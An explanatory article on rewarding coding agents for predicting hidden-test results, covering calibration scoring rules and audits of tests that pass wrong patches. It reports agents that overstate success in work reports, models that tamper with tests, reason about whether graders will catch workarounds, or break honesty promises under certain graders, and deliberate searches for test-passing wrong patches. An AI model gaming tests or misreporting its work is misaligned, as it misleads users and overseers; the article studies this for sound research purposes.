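# Hidden test suites as ground truth for rewarding models' self-assessment of their code

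## What is a model being rewarded for when it predicts hidden test results?

Coding agents are language models that read files, edit them, run commands and hand back a finished software change, largely without human help. They also describe the change, often in a few sentences saying that the bug is gone and everything works. Part of that description is a self-assessment, the model's statement of whether its code works, given as either a yes-or-no verdict or a probability. Developers can train a model to make better self-assessments by rewarding accurate ones. To check accuracy, they usually compare the self-assessment with the results of a suite of automated tests that the model could not see while it worked.

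Honest statements matter because developers who delegate a long task to an agent rarely watch each step, so the agent's report often becomes the main record of what happened, as Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They compared 435 reports from real working sessions with the logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. They also collected cases in which a user objected to a claim and the agent then conceded the point; 69% of those claims overstated success. In one case, an agent said its fix ensured that certain database tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, and the agent then discovered that its new routine discarded every database command. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem in review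 work. Agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs, and for every model, most of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report.

An estimate of the probability that a patch is correct is more useful than a yes-or-no verdict, provided the estimate is accurate. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes sending patches with low estimates to human reviewers and accepting those with high estimates automatically, but inaccurate estimates would let bugs through. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, does little to improve the estimates. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) observes that this reward encourages overconfident guessing, because a lucky guess scores as much as a well-founded answer and a confident mistake scores no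 worse than an admission of ignorance. The paper adds a second term to the reward for the accuracy of the stated confidence, and tests this method on question answering and mathematics, where an answer key exists. For code in a large repository, hidden tests stand in for the answer key.

### One task from start to finish

SymPy is a Python library for symbolic algebra. A user reported on GitHub, which hosts SymPy's code, that the library's `kernS` function crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. A developer later answered this report, called an issue, with a pull request (proposed changes for the maintainers to review and merge) that contained a fix and a new test. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents the case as an example of a well-made task from SWE-bench, a collection of such problems.

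The model receives the text of the issue and a copy of the repository from before the fix. It does not see the developer's fix or the new test. It explores the code, finds the variable named in Python's error message, and submits a patch, which is a file listing the lines to add and remove. In this kind of training, it also outputs a probability that the patch works. Suppose that probability is 80%.

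*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) sets out the grading procedure that most later collections follow. The grading program restores the repository to its starting state, adds the tests from the pull request, applies the model's patch and runs the tests, which fall into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests failed on the original code and must now pass. For the SymPy task, the relevant line checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` returns the expression `2*x/(x-1)`. Pass-to-pass tests passed before the fix and must still pass; they catch patches that fix the reported bug but break something else. The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. One failing or missing test fails the whole submission.

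The test result is the label, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and training uses it to set two rewards. The reward for the patch is the label itself. The reward for the stated probability is larger the closer that probability is to the label (the next section gives the exact formula). A stated probability of 80% therefore gets a large reward if the tests pass and a small one if they fail. Stating 95% instead would make the reward larger after a pass and smaller after a fail.

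### Where the tests come from

Nobody writes these tests for training. Jimenez and colleagues took about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 11,407 that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed test files. In each pull request, changes to files with a testing keyword in their path became the hidden tests, and all other changes became the gold patch, the human-written reference solution. Finally, they ran the tests with and without the gold patch and threw out every task that would not install or in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

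Later collections automate more of this and are far larger. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) offers 32,079 tasks for reinforcement learning, in 20 programming languages and with ready-built environments, and more than 120,000 other tasks without them.

A task enters such a collection after a check on only two pieces of code: the original must fail the tests and the gold patch must pass them. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, use the same check in their own training pipeline, with an agent that repairs the grading script until the check succeeds. They concede that this does not guarantee that the tests match the task description. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, explain that the check establishes that a model can earn the reward, but not that every correct fix earns it or that only correct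 fixes do.

Both gaps occur in real tasks. One issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, is about a function that ignores its `copy` argument. To pass the hidden test, code must give a deprecation warning in the exact wording that the developers agreed on in a discussion the model never sees. The task qualifies because the gold patch passes and the original code fails, but a programmer who reads the issue and makes the argument work also fails. As an example of incorrect code that passes, Zhang and colleagues describe a patch for the data library pandas that ignores an option named `into` and still passes every original test. They found the fault by running a counterexample.

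Tests are useful for training, which needs many thousands of verdicts, because they take few resources to run and need no human help. The Qwen Team compares them with two alternatives. Expert review is faithful to what people want and hard to fool, but it cannot scale. A second language model acting as judge scales well and can take the user's intent into account, but a model in training learns to exploit it. Tests scale and are fairly robust, but they cover only a small part of what the user meant.

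The weaknesses of model judges are a particular problem for self-assessment, because the judge is scoring a written account of how well the work went. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) notes that such judges' verdicts shift with the position and length of a response, and that judges can favour their own outputs. Yang and colleagues cite a simulator that learned to insert assurances of success into its output, which raised its scores from a judge without making it any more accurate. A test suite produces its label by executing the code, so the wording of the self-assessment cannot change it. A model can still cheat through its actions, for instance by tampering with the tests or looking up the original fix, and the Qwen Team recorded both.

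### Working code, passing tests and what the model says

Everything that follows depends on keeping three facts about a submission apart:

- whether the code works, which in Zhang and colleagues' definition means that it resolves the problem as described and breaks no existing behaviour
- whether the hidden tests pass
- what the model says, for example "80%".

The reward compares the model's prediction with the hidden test result. Whether the code actually works is not part of the calculation, because the training program can't observe it. So the model is rewarded for forecasting a test result, and a user who asks whether the code works gets a prediction of whether it will pass the tests. With ideal tests, the two questions would have the same answer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which explains why the company stopped reporting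 scores on that benchmark, describes ideal tests as ones that fully check the required behaviour, ignore incidental details of the implementation, and can't be passed with shortcuts.

Real tests make two kinds of error. A false positive is wrong code that passes the tests, and a false negative is correct code that fails them. The table shows both for 100 invented patches.

| | Tests pass | Tests fail | Total |
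|---|---|---|---|
| **Code is correct** | 36 | 4 (false negatives) | 40 |
| **Code is wrong** | 12 (false positives) | 48 | 60 |
| **Total** | 48 | 52 | 100 |

Of the 60 wrong patches, 12 pass, so the false-positive rate is 20%. Of the 48 passing patches, the same 12 are wrong, which is 25%. People mix these two figures up easily, and they behave differently. The 20% describes how the tests treat wrong code. The 25% depends on the model's skill as well. Suppose a stronger model gets 80 of 100 patches right and the tests err at the same rates as before. Then 72 correct patches and 4 wrong ones pass, and only about 5% of the passing patches are wrong. For a weak model with 10 correct patches, 9 correct and 18 wrong ones pass, and two thirds of the passes are wrong. The share of bad code among passing patches, measured on one model, therefore says little about the next, even when the tests stay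 the same. (The rates themselves can also move, since different models make different mistakes.)

A model that knew the frequencies in the table but nothing about any single patch would earn the most reward by forecasting 48%, the share of patches that pass, although 40% work. The 12 false positives raise the pass rate and the 4 false negatives lower it, so the forecast is off by only 8 points even though 16 of the 100 labels are wrong.

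### What makes a stated probability good

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the patches it gives an 80% chance of success will succeed. Researchers commonly measure calibration by sorting predictions into ten bins by stated probability. They find the gap between the average stated probability and the actual success rate in each bin, then average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. The result is the expected calibration error, which is zero when calibration is perfect. Models that haven't been trained for calibration tend to do badly. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2 Codex review patches from a coding agent built on the same model, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the harder collection. Its average estimate was 73%, but only 35% of the patches passed the benchmark's tests. This comparison measures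 calibration to the tests, and only indirectly to whether the code works.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to successes than to failures. The standard measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model can be well calibrated without discriminating well, and vice versa. If it gave 48% for every patch in the table, it would be perfectly calibrated to the tests but useless for deciding which patches to review. Estimates of 90% for every pass and 80% for every failure would separate the two perfectly but be badly overconfident. Calibration is easier to fix. Kaddour and colleagues cut the calibration error of the same GPT-5.2 Codex estimates from 0.42 to 0.01 with a simple mathematical rescaling. Because this kind of rescaling keeps the estimates in the same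 order, AUROC stayed at 0.58, only slightly better than guessing.

Discrimination can come from knowing which tasks are hard for the model or from knowing which of its attempts at a given task went well. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents to predict their own success in simulated household chores, text games and online shopping. In the household simulation, where the two could be separated, the trained agent recognised from its first step which tasks it would fail, but found it much harder to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A developer reviewing a particular patch mostly wants to know whether that attempt went well. The study doesn't show whether the finding carries over to code, since none of its tasks involved programming.

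### How the reward changes the model

Most of this work trains models with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt receives a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, then makes attempts with a positive result more likely and attempts with a negative result less likely. If only the patch is rewarded and three of eight attempts pass the tests, the average is 0.375, so each pass gets about +1.3 and each failure about −0.8. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Zhang and colleagues, who trained on patches alone and measured only coding skill, saw this with faulty tasks. Tasks that the model had failed in all eight tries before training, and whose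 tests rejected correct fixes, made up 11% of the groups in one training set but less than 1% of the groups with any difference in reward to learn from. Tasks that the model had also failed in all eight tries, but whose tests passed the audit, did earn some reward during training.

A reward for self-assessment removes that protection. Eight failed attempts with eight different stated probabilities of passing earn eight different rewards, and the update reinforces the attempts that stated the lowest. This is appropriate if the code was bad, but if the tests were failing correct code, the model learns to doubt correct work from a task that could teach it nothing about programming.

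## What does the reward teach when a test label is wrong?

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Each attempt earns one number, the label minus the Brier score of the stated probability. With *c* for the label (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and *q* for the stated probability, the formula is

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

In the SymPy example, the model's stated chance of passing was 80%. The reward is then 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 for a pass and 0 − 0.8² = −0.64 for a fail. Stating 95% instead would have raised the reward for a pass by about 0.04 and lowered the reward for a fail by about 0.26. Stating 95% therefore gives a higher expected reward only if a pass is more than seven times as likely as a fail, which means a chance of passing above 87.5%.

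### Why honesty pays

Let *r* be the chance that the tests pass, given what the model knows about its patch. Weighting the two outcomes by their chances and simplifying gives

expected reward = *r*² − (*q* − *r*)²

The stated probability *q* appears only in the last term, which penalizes any gap between *q* and *r*. If a patch has a 70% chance of passing, the model's expected reward is 0.49 when it states 70%, 0.45 when it states 90% and 0.40 when it states 100%. A scoring rule like this one, under which stating the true probability always gives the best expected score, is called proper.

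An honest model's expected reward is *r*², which rises with *r*, so it also does best by submitting the patch most likely to pass. Damani and colleagues prove both results as one theorem. The theorem describes the behaviour that maximises expected reward, but trained models fall short of it. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) found that models trained with this reward were still overconfident on unfamiliar question types and lost some accuracy compared with models trained on correctness alone.

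### Why the penalty needs a limit

A coding model can make its result easy to forecast by submitting an empty patch, which is certain to fail. Under the formula above, an empty patch with a stated probability of 0% gets a reward of 0, while an honest attempt has an expected reward of *r*², which is never negative. The model therefore can't increase its expected reward by giving up.

Under some other proper scoring rules, an empty patch can score better than an honest attempt. The logarithmic score, for example, subtracts a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, and this penalty has no upper limit. Suppose the reward uses natural logarithms and weights correctness and the penalty equally. If an attempt has a 30% chance of passing and the model reports 30%, the expected reward is 0.30 for correctness minus an average penalty of 0.61,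 or −0.31. An empty patch that the model reports as certain to fail scores 0, so it is the better choice. An honest attempt beats the empty patch only if its chance of passing is above about 65%.

Damani and colleagues give the general condition, which is that for any stated probability *q*, the penalty after a success must never exceed the penalty after a failure by more than the reward for a correct answer. For the Brier score, the difference between the two penalties is 1 − 2*q*, which is at most 1, so a correctness reward of 1 is enough. For the logarithmic score, the difference grows without limit as *q* approaches zero, so no fixed reward is large enough.

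They also tested this in a small guessing game. A model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options, then had to predict the next draw or give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave the invalid answer almost every time, which made its calibration nearly perfect and its accuracy zero. The one trained with the Brier score kept guessing and was right 34% of the time. The logarithmic version didn't do this on questions about encyclopedia text, so the danger depends on the task. Hard repository tasks look more like the guessing game, because many attempts have a low chance of passing.

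The correctness term matters as much as the limit. When Damani and colleagues rewarded calibration alone, a model that had already learned to answer questions began to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that standard GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same credit, so a reward for an accurate forecast also reinforces the bad answer that made the forecast easy. Applying the calibration reward only to the part of the output about confidence prevented the collapse.

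### The same error rates on every task

Damani and colleagues write the proof for an "arbitrary binary correctness signal", so it doesn't depend on what the label means. It also holds for hidden tests, where the reward favours an honest estimate of the chance that the tests pass. In their mathematics experiments, Damani and colleagues largely avoided wrong labels by keeping only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly. They had found that errors in automatic checking could make training unstable.

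Now let *p* be the chance that the code works, *a* the false-positive rate and *b* the false-negative rate. A patch can pass in two ways. It can work and get through the tests, which has probability *p*(1 − *b*), or it can be broken and get through anyway, which has probability (1 − *p*)*a*. Adding the two gives the best statement:

*r* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves a general version of this formula for classifiers that learn from mislabelled examples. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checking, uses the same expression for rewards in reinforcement learning.

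Suppose the tests pass 20% of wrong patches and fail 10% of correct ones. If a patch has probability *p* of being correct, the model does best by stating 0.2 + 0.7*p*. That is 23.5% for a patch with a 5% chance of being correct and 86.5% for one with a 95% chance. The best answer is never below 20% or above 90%, even when the model is certain whether its code works. The reward therefore teaches the model to overstate the chance that a patch is correct when that chance is below two-thirds and to understate it when it is above.

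A calibration check against the same tests wouldn't find anything wrong. When the model gives patches a probability of 23.5%, that share of them pass, and the expected calibration error is zero, even though only 5% of these patches work. An evaluator needs other evidence about the code, such as expert review or better tests, to find the gap between passing and working.

As long as *a* and *b* add up to less than 1, a patch that is more likely to work still gets a higher number, and anyone who knew the two rates could convert the numbers back (a later section covers such corrections). If the rates add up to exactly 1, correct and wrong patches pass equally often, so the best number to state is *a* for every patch. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) shows that this is the only case in which the observed outcome carries no information about the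 truth.

The same errors affect coding skill differently. With the rates above, a correct patch has a 90% chance of earning the patch reward and a wrong one has a 20% chance, so training still favours correct patches. Gupta and Joshi explain that subtracting the group's average reward cancels *a* and leaves a learning signal multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*, here 0.7. Uniform label error therefore weakens the training signal for code without changing its direction. For self-assessment, it shifts the number the model is trained to report, so longer training brings the model closer to the wrong number. Coding scores that stay high under noisy labels are therefore no evidence that the model's statements about its code are still accurate.

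### Error rates that depend on the task

Menon and colleagues let each case have its own error rates, and the formula then applies case by case. Suppose one task has thin tests that pass 80% of wrong patches and never fail a correct one, and the model has written a patch with a 10% chance of working. The probability that earns it the most reward on average is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 82%. On another task, where thorough tests make almost no errors, the model has written a patch with a 70% chance of working, and the best probability to state is about 70%. The patch that is probably broken gets the higher number, so the stated probabilities no longer rank patches by their chance of working. No single conversion can restore the ranking, because the right conversion differs between the two tasks.

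Overly strict tests have the opposite effect. In one task from DVC, a data-versioning tool, Zhang and colleagues found a hidden test that relies on a private method and a private flag that the issue never names. If tests like this failed 90% of correct patches and all wrong ones, a patch with a 95% chance of working would pass with a probability of 0.1 × 0.95, so the model should state 9.5%. The user would then be warned that a sound fix will probably fail.

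Error rates do vary this much in real training data. In the collection that Zhang and colleagues audited, 74% of the tasks that a small model never solved had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. Tests also accepted wrong code on some tasks but not on others. Of 432 tasks with at least one passing patch, 224 had a passing patch that the researchers could show was wrong. The true number may be higher, because they counted only faults that a counterexample exposed. An average error rate would describe few of these tasks well.

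How much harm this does depends on whether the model can tell which tasks have thin tests. Suppose half the tasks have the thin tests described above, half have perfect tests, and every patch has a 10% chance of working. A model that can't tell which is which should state 46% every time, because 46% of its patches pass. A model that can tell should state 82% on the thinly tested tasks and 10% on the others, which raises its expected reward by 0.13 per attempt. The reward therefore encourages the model to learn to judge the tests. A model that does so is accurate on the well-tested half but 72 points too high on the other half, whereas a model that can't is 36 points too high on both. Learning to judge the tests thus doubles the mean squared error against the true chance that a patch works, although both models have zero calibration error against the tests.

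Whether label error looks uniform depends partly on what the model can predict. Damani and colleagues note that the result of checking an answer is settled once the model has given it, so any uncertainty comes from the limits of what the model knows or can compute. A given wrong patch will normally pass every time or fail every time. A false-positive rate of 20% looks random only to a model that can't predict which wrong patches the tests will miss. As models get better at predicting this, the reward favours using those predictions.

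A model has many clues to what the hidden tests are like. The repository usually contains older tests by the same developers, which show how thorough those developers tend to be and which parts of the code they neglect. A vague issue suggests that the tests may require details it doesn't mention. A model can learn to use these clues without intending to mislead, because it only has to pick up features that correlate with passing, as it would for any other forecast.

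There is also evidence that models in training reason about how they will be graded. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes a version of the o3 model that, given an impossible coding task, reasoned about whether hidden tests would catch its workaround. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took copies of o3 from different stages of one training run and trained them further on invented documents about what graders reward. A late version broke an explicit promise of honesty in 87% of runs when the documents described a grader that favoured finishing the task, and in 9% when they described one that favoured honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. This supports the idea that training can make models more sensitive to their graders, but the experiment tested promises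 and coding style, not stated probabilities, so it doesn't show that models predict errors in the tests.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) also found that the pattern of errors matters, though it measured how well models solved a task, not how well they assessed their own work. The researchers planted errors in a simple task, and learning sometimes slowed, sometimes levelled off and sometimes collapsed. The overall error rate did not reliably predict which would happen. For self-assessment, the reason to look beyond the overall rate comes from the formula.

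### Would a yes-or-no verdict be safer?

A developer could ask the model only whether the patch works, instead of asking for a probability, and give a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label. The model then does best by answering yes whenever the tests are more likely to pass than to fail. With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, this is the case when the patch has more than a 43% chance of working. With a perfect label the threshold would be 50%, so the label errors change the verdict only for patches with a 43% to 50% chance of working. When the model states a probability, the same errors make it inaccurate for nearly every patch.

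If the two error rates are equal and below one half, a cut-off of 50% stays at 50%. Menon and colleagues prove that this holds even when the shared rate varies from case to case, and that every other cut-off shifts. Suppose a developer wants to merge patches automatically if they have at least a 90% chance of working. With both error rates at 10%, a patch with a 90% chance gets a stated probability of 82%, so the developer would have to lower the cut-off to 82%, and would need to know the error rate to do it.

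A stated probability can be seen as a set of accept-or-reject verdicts, one for each threshold *t* that it might have to reach. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) makes this exact. An accepted answer scores 1 − *t* if it is right and −*t* if it is wrong, and a rejected answer scores 0. Adding up these scores for every threshold from 0 to 1 and doubling the total gives the RLCR reward. Under uniform test errors, only the threshold *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is two thirds in the running example, still separates the patches as it should. A developer who requires 95% would never accept a patch, because no stated probability exceeds 90%.

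Verdicts lose their advantage when test errors are heavily skewed toward passing or toward failing. If the tests pass more than half of all wrong patches, and pass correct patches at least as often, the best verdict is "yes" for every patch, including those the model knows are broken. If the tests fail more than half of all correct patches, the best verdict is "no" for every patch. The table compares the two kinds of statement for the cases above.

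| Tests | *a* | *b* | Chance that the code works | Best stated probability | Best verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate errors | 0.2 | 0.1 | 5% | 23.5% | No |
| Moderate errors | 0.2 | 0.1 | 95% | 86.5% | Yes |
| Thin | 0.8 | 0 | 10% | 82% | Yes (wrong) |
| Overly strict | 0 | 0.9 | 95% | 9.5% | No (wrong) |

A verdict also gives the model less to learn from than a numerical confidence does. Damani and colleagues trained a version that could decline to answer for half a point. When they later asked it for a numerical confidence, it was worse calibrated than the model trained with RLCR. They explain that such a reward teaches only which side of the threshold an answer falls on.

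### Is a forecast of the tests good enough?

One could still read the number simply as a forecast of test results. An 82% chance of passing doesn't mislead anyone who knows that it refers to passing the tests, and some users need only that forecast. A team whose release process runs the same tests may want to know whether a patch is worth an expensive full run. A company comparing agents on a benchmark wants to predict scores, which the tests determine even when they are faulty. For these users *r* is the right quantity, and the reward trains the model to state it.

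Someone who wants working code needs to know *p*, the chance that the code works, and the label on the number doesn't give it. On the thinly tested task, 82% meant a 10% chance that the code works. If the tests made each kind of error 2% of the time, the same 82% would mean an 83% chance. The reader can't tell these cases apart without knowing how good the tests are, and the tests are hidden from the reader as well as from the model.

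Outside training, a person who asks an agent to fix a bug in a private project often has no finished test suite to grade the result. A model trained on this reward would then be predicting how its patch would do on the kind of tests used in training. The user with the missing database tables in the previous section would have had no use for that prediction.

Many patches that pass their tests may not be useful. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The patches came from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025, which, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. Maintainers can also reject code that works. Still, if the same proportion held for a new patch,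 and maintainers accepted nothing that failed the tests, a perfectly calibrated 90% chance of passing would mean about a 45% chance of being merged.

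## How often do hidden tests pass code that is wrong?

The false-positive rate *a* in the formulas above is the share of wrong patches that pass the tests. To measure it directly, an auditor would have to judge every patch, including those that failed. Most auditors use easier methods, either looking for wrong patches among those that passed or checking whether any wrong patch passes a given task's tests. Their results range from under 1% to almost 60%, and much of that spread comes from counting different things.

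### Patches from agents that tried to solve the task

Most audits use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that professional developers screened for vague descriptions and unfair tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined all 877 passing patches that three agents produced on it. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. Wang and colleagues also ran the rest of each project's tests, and 7.8% of the patches failed at least one test that the gold patch passed. They ignored tests of coding style, and they excluded tests that fail by chance by repeating the disputed tests 20 times on the gold patch.

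Wang and colleagues then had a language model compare each patch with the gold patch and write tests that pass on one and fail on the other, a method they call PatchDiff. It exposed a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the patches. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. In one undecided case, the issue was a crash when saving a matplotlib figure. The agent's patch stops the crash but leaves the reloaded figure without its drawing surface, whereas the gold patch keeps it, and the issue doesn't specify what should happen. From the 22 clear errors, they estimate that 11.0% of all passing patches are wrong. If all the undecided patches were also wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%.

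Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, had GPT-4o write extra tests, and two experienced testers reviewed the cases in which a passing patch and the gold patch gave different results. They found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks, and 92 of the 584 passing patches on those tasks (15.7%) were wrong. On SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 simpler tasks, they found 23 tasks with insufficient tests, and 170 of the 599 passing patches on those (28.4%) were wrong. These percentages cover only tasks known to have weak tests, so they overstate the problem for each benchmark as a whole.

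Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, ran the UTBoost tests on 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents across all of SWE-bench Verified. The tests rejected 105, or about 1%. In their own method, SWE-ABS, a model writes tests for the code around the gold patch, including lines that no earlier test ran. It then writes faulty variants of the gold patch, called mutants, and adds a test to catch each mutant that still passes. These tests rejected 2,184 of the same patches, or 19.8%, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

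Some of the rejected patches may be acceptable. The SWE-ABS team inspected the new tests by hand and corrected those for 53 tasks, which had required some detail of the gold patch. Leaving out these tasks lowers the share of rejected patches to 15.2%. Even the paper's opening example is debatable. The task is to make Django, a web framework, pass a database password to another program through an environment variable. The gold patch converts the password to text first. Another 25 patches don't, so they fail if someone has set the password as a number. The team counts all 25 as wrong, although its summary of the request doesn't mention numeric passwords.

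Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, try to exclude differences that the task allows. An agent running on GPT-5.5 splits the task description into separate requirements, looks for any that the submitted patch might violate, and writes a test for each suspected violation. A test counts only if the gold patch passes it and the submitted patch fails it. Another agent then checks, from the description alone, whether the task requires the behavior being tested. Yao and colleagues applied this method to 4,487 passing submissions from recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models on five benchmarks and found a confirmed violation in 34.4%. The share was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose creators wrote its tests from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from pull requests.

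The share of passing patches that are wrong is almost four times as high on SWE-bench Pro as on SWE-bench Verified, but this share also depends on how many wrong patches the model writes. Yao and colleagues used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both benchmarks. It passed the tests in 805 of 1,000 attempts on Verified and 751 of 1,462 on Pro. If every failed attempt was wrong and every pass without a confirmed violation was right, the model made 256 wrong attempts on Verified, of which 61 passed, and 930 on Pro, of which 219 passed. The false-positive rate, meaning the share of wrong attempts that pass, is then 24% on both benchmarks, and the same calculation gives 27% for DeepSWE. So the tests of the three benchmarks seem about equally likely to pass wrong code, and the model writes more wrong code on the harder benchmarks. The true rates are higher if some failed attempts were correct or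 the audit missed errors, and lower if the audit counted correct patches as wrong.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) checked 1,344 passing DeepSWE patches from the five highest-scoring models with downloadable patches. Of these, 542 (40%) gave a different answer from the reference solution on something the instructions state. Two models reviewed these differences and agreed that 47 patches were wrong, but a stricter model review confirmed only 12, or 0.9% of the total. Rajan calls the 0.9% figure a lower bound, and it excludes tasks whose tests Rajan had already repaired. The patches and reviewing models also differ from those in the TestJack audit. Still, 40% is close to the 43.5% that Yao and colleagues report, which suggests that the two audits' error rates differ mostly because of which differences each counted as errors.

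### Searching for wrong patches on purpose

All of these patches came from agents trying to solve the task. Rajan also measured how easily a model can find a wrong patch that passes when it tries to. Along with the issue, the model saw the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the gold patch. It then proposed up to three patches meant to pass without solving the problem. Rajan ran this attack on 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from Django and the astronomy library Astropy. To compare a passing patch with the gold patch, another model wrote a script that ran both on 6 to 12 inputs. A task counted as hackable if any passing patch gave a different result from the gold patch on at least one input.

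Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 of the 49 tasks, or 22.4%. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, averaged 57.8% over three runs and succeeded on 35 of the 49 tasks at least once. Both models faced the same tests, so a hackability rate depends on the attacker as much as on the tests, and a rate measured today will probably be too low for the next model.

A model in training doesn't see the gold patch, and when Rajan withheld the gold patch excerpt, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%. Some differences also don't matter to the person who reported the problem. If we count only differences on inputs stated in the issue, the rates are 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5, or 10.2% for Sonnet 5.5 without the excerpt. Even without the excerpt, the attacker saw the fail-to-pass tests, which a model in training doesn't see.

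Comparing the attacker's passing "exploits" with the gold patch is essential. Without the excerpt, 31% of them were the gold fix itself, because the shortest way to pass a test is often to fix the bug.

Weak tests may also help agents that aren't looking for a shortcut. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench, the agents' solve rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of the same rated difficulty. Most of this gap exists because some tasks are easier to pass by any means. When Rajan compared hackable tasks only with tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could pass at all, a real but modest difference remained.

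Hidden tests can still pass wrong code after a benchmark has been repaired. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring faulty tasks before SWE-bench Pro V2 was released, but Sonnet 5.5 still found wrong patches that pass the hidden tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. It also found them on 9 of 112 DeepSWE tasks. Both counts use a stricter rule, under which a patch counts as wrong only if it fails an additional test that the reference solution passes.

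### Wrong patches in training data

The labels that matter most for self-assessment training are those in training sets, and Rajan checked three such sets. One is SWE-smith, a collection of tasks made by inserting bugs into working code. Its release also includes 5,016 recorded working sessions that were used to train a coding model. Each session was kept because its patch passed the tests. Rajan excluded patches identical to the gold fix, ran one patch per task from 12 projects, and got a usable comparison for 873 patches.

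Of these 873 patches, 530 behaved differently from the gold fix on some input, and 169 did so on a case the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 169 and judged 60 of them to be wrong fixes, or 6.9% of the 873. It judged 18 unclear and 91 harmless, for example because only the order or formatting of the output differed. A different model, which didn't see those verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 and called 32 more patches wrong. The rate is 6.4% if both reviewers must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. No person labelled any of these cases.

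The same procedure found that 5.4% of 485 passing patches were wrong in R2E-Gym, a training set that uses real changes from software projects. In Open-SWE-Traces, which Nvidia released in October 2026, it found that 2.3% of 384 were wrong, which Rajan again considers a lower bound. Zhang and colleagues found that 26.1% of a small model's passing patches on SWE-Gym tasks were wrong. All of these are shares of passing patches, so none can be used in place of *a*. They also come from collections that someone had already filtered by test results, and a model may produce a different mix of patches during reinforcement learning.

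### Why the figures differ so much

The table sets out the main measurements with what each one counted.

| Audit | What it examined | What counted as wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877 passing patches, SWE-bench Verified | People judged that it misses the issue or breaks something | 11.0% of patches (estimate) |
| Yu and colleagues, UTBoost | 584 passing patches on 26 Verified tasks with weak tests | It fails an added test that people reviewed | 15.7% of patches |
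| Yu and colleagues, SWE-ABS | 11,041 passing patches, SWE-bench Verified | It fails a strengthened test that the gold patch passes | 19.8% of patches |
| Yao and colleagues | 805 passing patches, SWE-bench Verified | A test shows that it violates a requirement of the task | 7.6% of patches |
| Rajan, attacks | 49 Verified tasks | It behaves differently from the gold patch on any tested input | 22.4% or 57.8% of tasks |
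| Rajan, training data | 873 passing patches, SWE-smith | A model judged it a wrong fix after a difference on a case in the issue | 6.9% of patches |

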